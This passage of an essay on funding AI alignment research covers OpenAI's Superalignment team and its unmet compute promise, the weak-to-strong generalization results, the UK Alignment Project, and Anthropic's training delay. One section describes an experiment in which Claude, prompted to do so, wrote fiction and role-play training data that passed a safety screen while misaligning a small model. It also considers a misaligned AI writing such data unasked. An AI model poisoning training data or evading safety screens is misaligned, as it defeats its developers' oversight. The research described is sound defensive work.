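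The field's early growth gave some evidence for both sides of the debate. One participant noticed many new research groups around 2022 but thought nearly all their research programmes were at least five years old. Top researchers had complained to him that newcomers with little background were making it harder to do good work. His opponent counted only about 150 people working full-time on technical AI safety and thought it would be surprising if that were the best number. Both could be right, since a field can be too small and still have no good way to add people.

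### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI proposed to make up for the shortage of alignment researchers by building AI that could do the research. *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would try to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than people). OpenAI dedicated 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, to be used over the same four years.

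OpenAI admitted that it had no solution and that its training with human preferences would not be enough for AI whose work people could not judge. It was making a large commitment before it had a method, but it did have a plan for finding one. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the podcast AXRP from the same month, describes the plan's two stages. The team would first build an AI that people could trust and that could do alignment research about as well as a person. It would then run this AI on vast amounts of computing power to do the rest of the research.

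The plan depended on being able to trust the first such AI. OpenAI planned to use other AI systems to help people judge its work, and to study how it behaved on tasks that nobody could judge. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to find out whether its tests could detect them.

Aschenbrenner, who contributed to the announcement, had earlier described the general idea of using AI to align AI as the closest thing to a real plan, but "underwhelmingly unambitious", and wanted it as a backup. The idea depended on AI improving slowly enough for each generation to help align the next, but Soares expected AI to become good at improving AI long before it could help much with alignment.

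### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The team's main published result tested a small part of this plan. Researchers in 2023 could not study people supervising an AI more capable than themselves, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with a weak AI model. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, and it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels.

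The large model could have learned to copy the small one's mistakes. The researchers hoped that it already knew enough to work out what the task was and do it better than its teacher. To measure this, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do, and calculated

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the student gets 75 per cent. If the same large model gets 90 per cent when it learns from correct answers, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90.

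That is about what happened when a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, taught GPT-4 a set of 22 language tasks. The researchers then changed the training to encourage confident predictions, so that GPT-4 could keep its own answer when the teacher was wrong. This usually recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap. But the results were much worse when the models had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the task closest to the way OpenAI aligned its products. No technique worked well on every kind of task.

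Burns and colleagues concluded that today's training methods would probably work poorly on superhuman models without more research. They also listed reasons the real problem might be harder than their version of it. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks in the experiments well, whereas no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability. A future model may also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

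Even so, the work gave alignment researchers a number that other groups could try to improve, which the field had mostly lacked. Anyone with a weak model and a strong one can repeat the experiment. But the number is limited as a measure of progress because researchers need the correct answers to calculate it, and the team was mainly concerned with tasks for which nobody has them.

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* also offered outsiders $10 million for research on this kind of training, on interpretability and on using AI to help people supervise AI.

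### The missing computing power

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source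 disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start.

The promise was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years with most of the total at the end. The announcement also did not clearly promise the full 20 per cent to the team. In it, the company called the team its main bet on basic research, but said that many other teams would contribute to aligning superintelligence.

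In the summer of 2024, OpenAI was asked in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) whether it would honour the commitment. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the company's answer that it would still give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Safety-related research is broader than the alignment of superintelligence and might include work on current products. OpenAI and the team's former members could therefore both have been telling the truth, especially if the company planned to provide most of the computing power late in that period.

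The value of OpenAI's promise, even if kept in full, depended on how fast the company grew. In a hypothetical case, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 2,000 over the next four years, the promised 20 units would be 1 per cent of what it used.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by emphasising tests of models in development over theories about future ones. Their response defended the company and also expressed a disagreement about research. But many of the people who had been working on the longer-term problem left. Judging by the departures listed in Fortune (2024), at least five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left OpenAI by August 2024.

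Superalignment is a poor test of whether large sums can solve alignment without a method, because the team had neither the promised resources nor the promised time. It is better evidence about who should control the money, because every chip the team used was one OpenAI could have used to build or sell products. The polio foundation had no products that required the monkeys its researchers needed. A donor making a similar commitment could at least state the amount for each year and put the money under someone else's control.

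### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund's partners include governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60.

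The table compares this with the Future of Life Institute's competition ten years earlier. The dollar figures for the Alignment Project use the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution.

| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Almost 300 | More than 800 |
| Projects funded | 37 | 60 |
| Share of applications funded | About 12% | About 7% |
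| Total | About $7 million | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Average per project | About $190,000 | £450,000 (about $600,000) |

The later fund gave each project about three times as much, not adjusted for inflation. Many of the 2015 grants had been too small to pay for a graduate student, so larger grants probably remove one obstacle. The number of applications also grew faster than the number of projects funded, but we can't tell from this how many of the applications were good.

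The winners come from subjects such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Three examples show how different their approaches are:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Its designers also want the checking part to have as few goals of its own as possible.
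- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives. They are studying, for example, what an AI should remember or forget about its users.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the results of training easier to predict. They are working on a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

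This variety is a sensible hedge if nobody knows how a solution would work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a similar reason for its $7.5 million contribution. The company says its own research focuses on methods that need its strongest models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to develop ideas that would still matter if those methods stopped working on more capable AI. If all the large companies share a mistaken assumption, a group of economists or physicists may be less likely to share it.

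The same variety raises two older worries. Open Philanthropy found after the 2015 competition that researchers sometimes relabelled existing work as AI safety, so a fund that invites experts from many subjects needs reviewers who can recognise this. The Stanford project also shows how hard it is to separate safety research from progress in AI. Its researchers will test whether a change to the network speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, companies could use it to build stronger models, even if it doesn't make them easier to steer.

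The fund is less than eighteen months old, so it is too early to judge the research, but the fund's future is already uncertain. UK AISI promised to open applications for another round in the summer. By August 2026, however, its *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. After the NIH doubling, researchers suffered most from hiring in expectation of money that did not come. Sixty projects are unlikely to cause harm on that scale, but a mathematician deciding whether to leave an established subject would want to know whether there will be another grant.

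Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, works on a larger scale. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months through a call for technical proposals that closed in April 2025, and had substantially more available if enough applications were good. The grants could fund anything from small payments for the use of AI models to the founding of new organisations.

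By 2026 the foundation's staff expected to give away around $1 billion in a year for work on AI, nearly all of it from the donors behind Good Ventures. They also expected to advise other funders. The sum is more than 500 times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute spent in 2014, though it covers a wider range of work. Smaller funds still make grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

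The shortage was now of grantmakers' time. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving said they had received no good applications to fill some important gaps. They began looking for people who could found organisations to fill them, which takes much more staff time per dollar than choosing among proposals. To free up that time, they reluctantly closed an open call. The foundation has since launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new projects.

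The number of researchers has also grown, but nobody counts them consistently. Estimates from around 2022 ranged from 150 to 300 people working full-time on technical AI safety. UK AISI alone has since hired more than 100 technical staff, though not all of them work on alignment. Donors, who would have struggled to find enough people to pay in 2014, can find hundreds of applicants in 2026 but may have difficulty judging them.

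### Paying for research with computing power

AI systems that do research could reduce the need to recruit people. The number of qualified people changes slowly, because students have to finish their doctorates and physicists have to be persuaded to change subject. A funder who can buy research labour as computing power can expand much faster. This is the second stage of the Superalignment plan, and it is easier to imagine now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

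In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic gave an example of what automated research can do in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told the company's model, Claude, to write training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

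The task suited an AI because it could make many attempts and learn from the screen which ones would pass. More computing power led to more progress, in this case by exposing a weakness that the company can now try to fix. Many alignment questions offer no such feedback. An AI asked for a theory of a network's goals may produce a hundred in an afternoon, but people would still have to find out whether any of them is true.

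The experiment also shows why it matters whether people can trust an automated researcher. Balcells Obeso and colleagues knew the data was harmful because they had asked for it. If a misaligned AI wrote such data without being asked, a company that relied on the screen could train its next model on that data. The company's checks on its own AI would then have the weakness that Soares saw in human institutions.

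Checking already seems to be a growing problem for scientists in general. Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*, published in September 2026. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that when early stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

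The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and is not about alignment, but simple arithmetic supports its conclusion. Suppose a project takes 50 days of reading, programming and writing and 50 days of tests. If AI does the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55 days instead of 100. Even a hundred times as much AI labour cannot bring it below 50 days unless the AI also speeds up the tests.

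A donor who expects cheap and capable AI researchers in two years has a reason to keep some money until then, because the same sum will buy more work. But the AI will need precise questions and good ways to check its answers, and early money can pay people to prepare both now. The polio foundation's early training of virologists served a similar purpose. For alignment, the preparation might include models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, measures such as the share of the gap recovered, and people practised at finding mistakes in research done by AI.

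Access is another limit. OpenAI points out that independent researchers struggle to do work that needs the strongest models and a great deal of computing power. A donor can rent computers and pay to use the models that companies sell, and the Alignment Project offers its grantees credits for both. But the companies also have stronger, unreleased models, and they decide how much to use them for alignment and how much for building the next model. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI put other work ahead of its Superalignment team's requests for computing power.

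### Delay as a way to gain time

Money and AI labour cannot shorten every step, so some people have tried to gain time by delaying AI development. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

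In effect, Anthropic was trying to gain serial time by accepting a weaker position against competitors. Staff could use the six weeks for work they had to finish before training started, such as securing the computers. Safety researchers would also have more time to study existing models.

The wider effect was probably very small. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies can keep training their own models.

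Amodei announced another measure that is better suited to using AI as research labour. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If its safety researchers can use the model during those 14 days, they will have the company's best automated labour before anyone uses it to build a successor. Two weeks is a short time for human researchers, but a team with many fast automated researchers and good tests might get a lot done.

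Neither measure would help much with research steps that people have to take one after another. If a donor were funding six such steps of two years each, a six-week delay would add time for less than a tenth of one step, even if every company joined in. Soares and the reader who hoped for a 30-year project were thinking of restrictions that last for years and bind everyone, which no company or donor can bring about alone.
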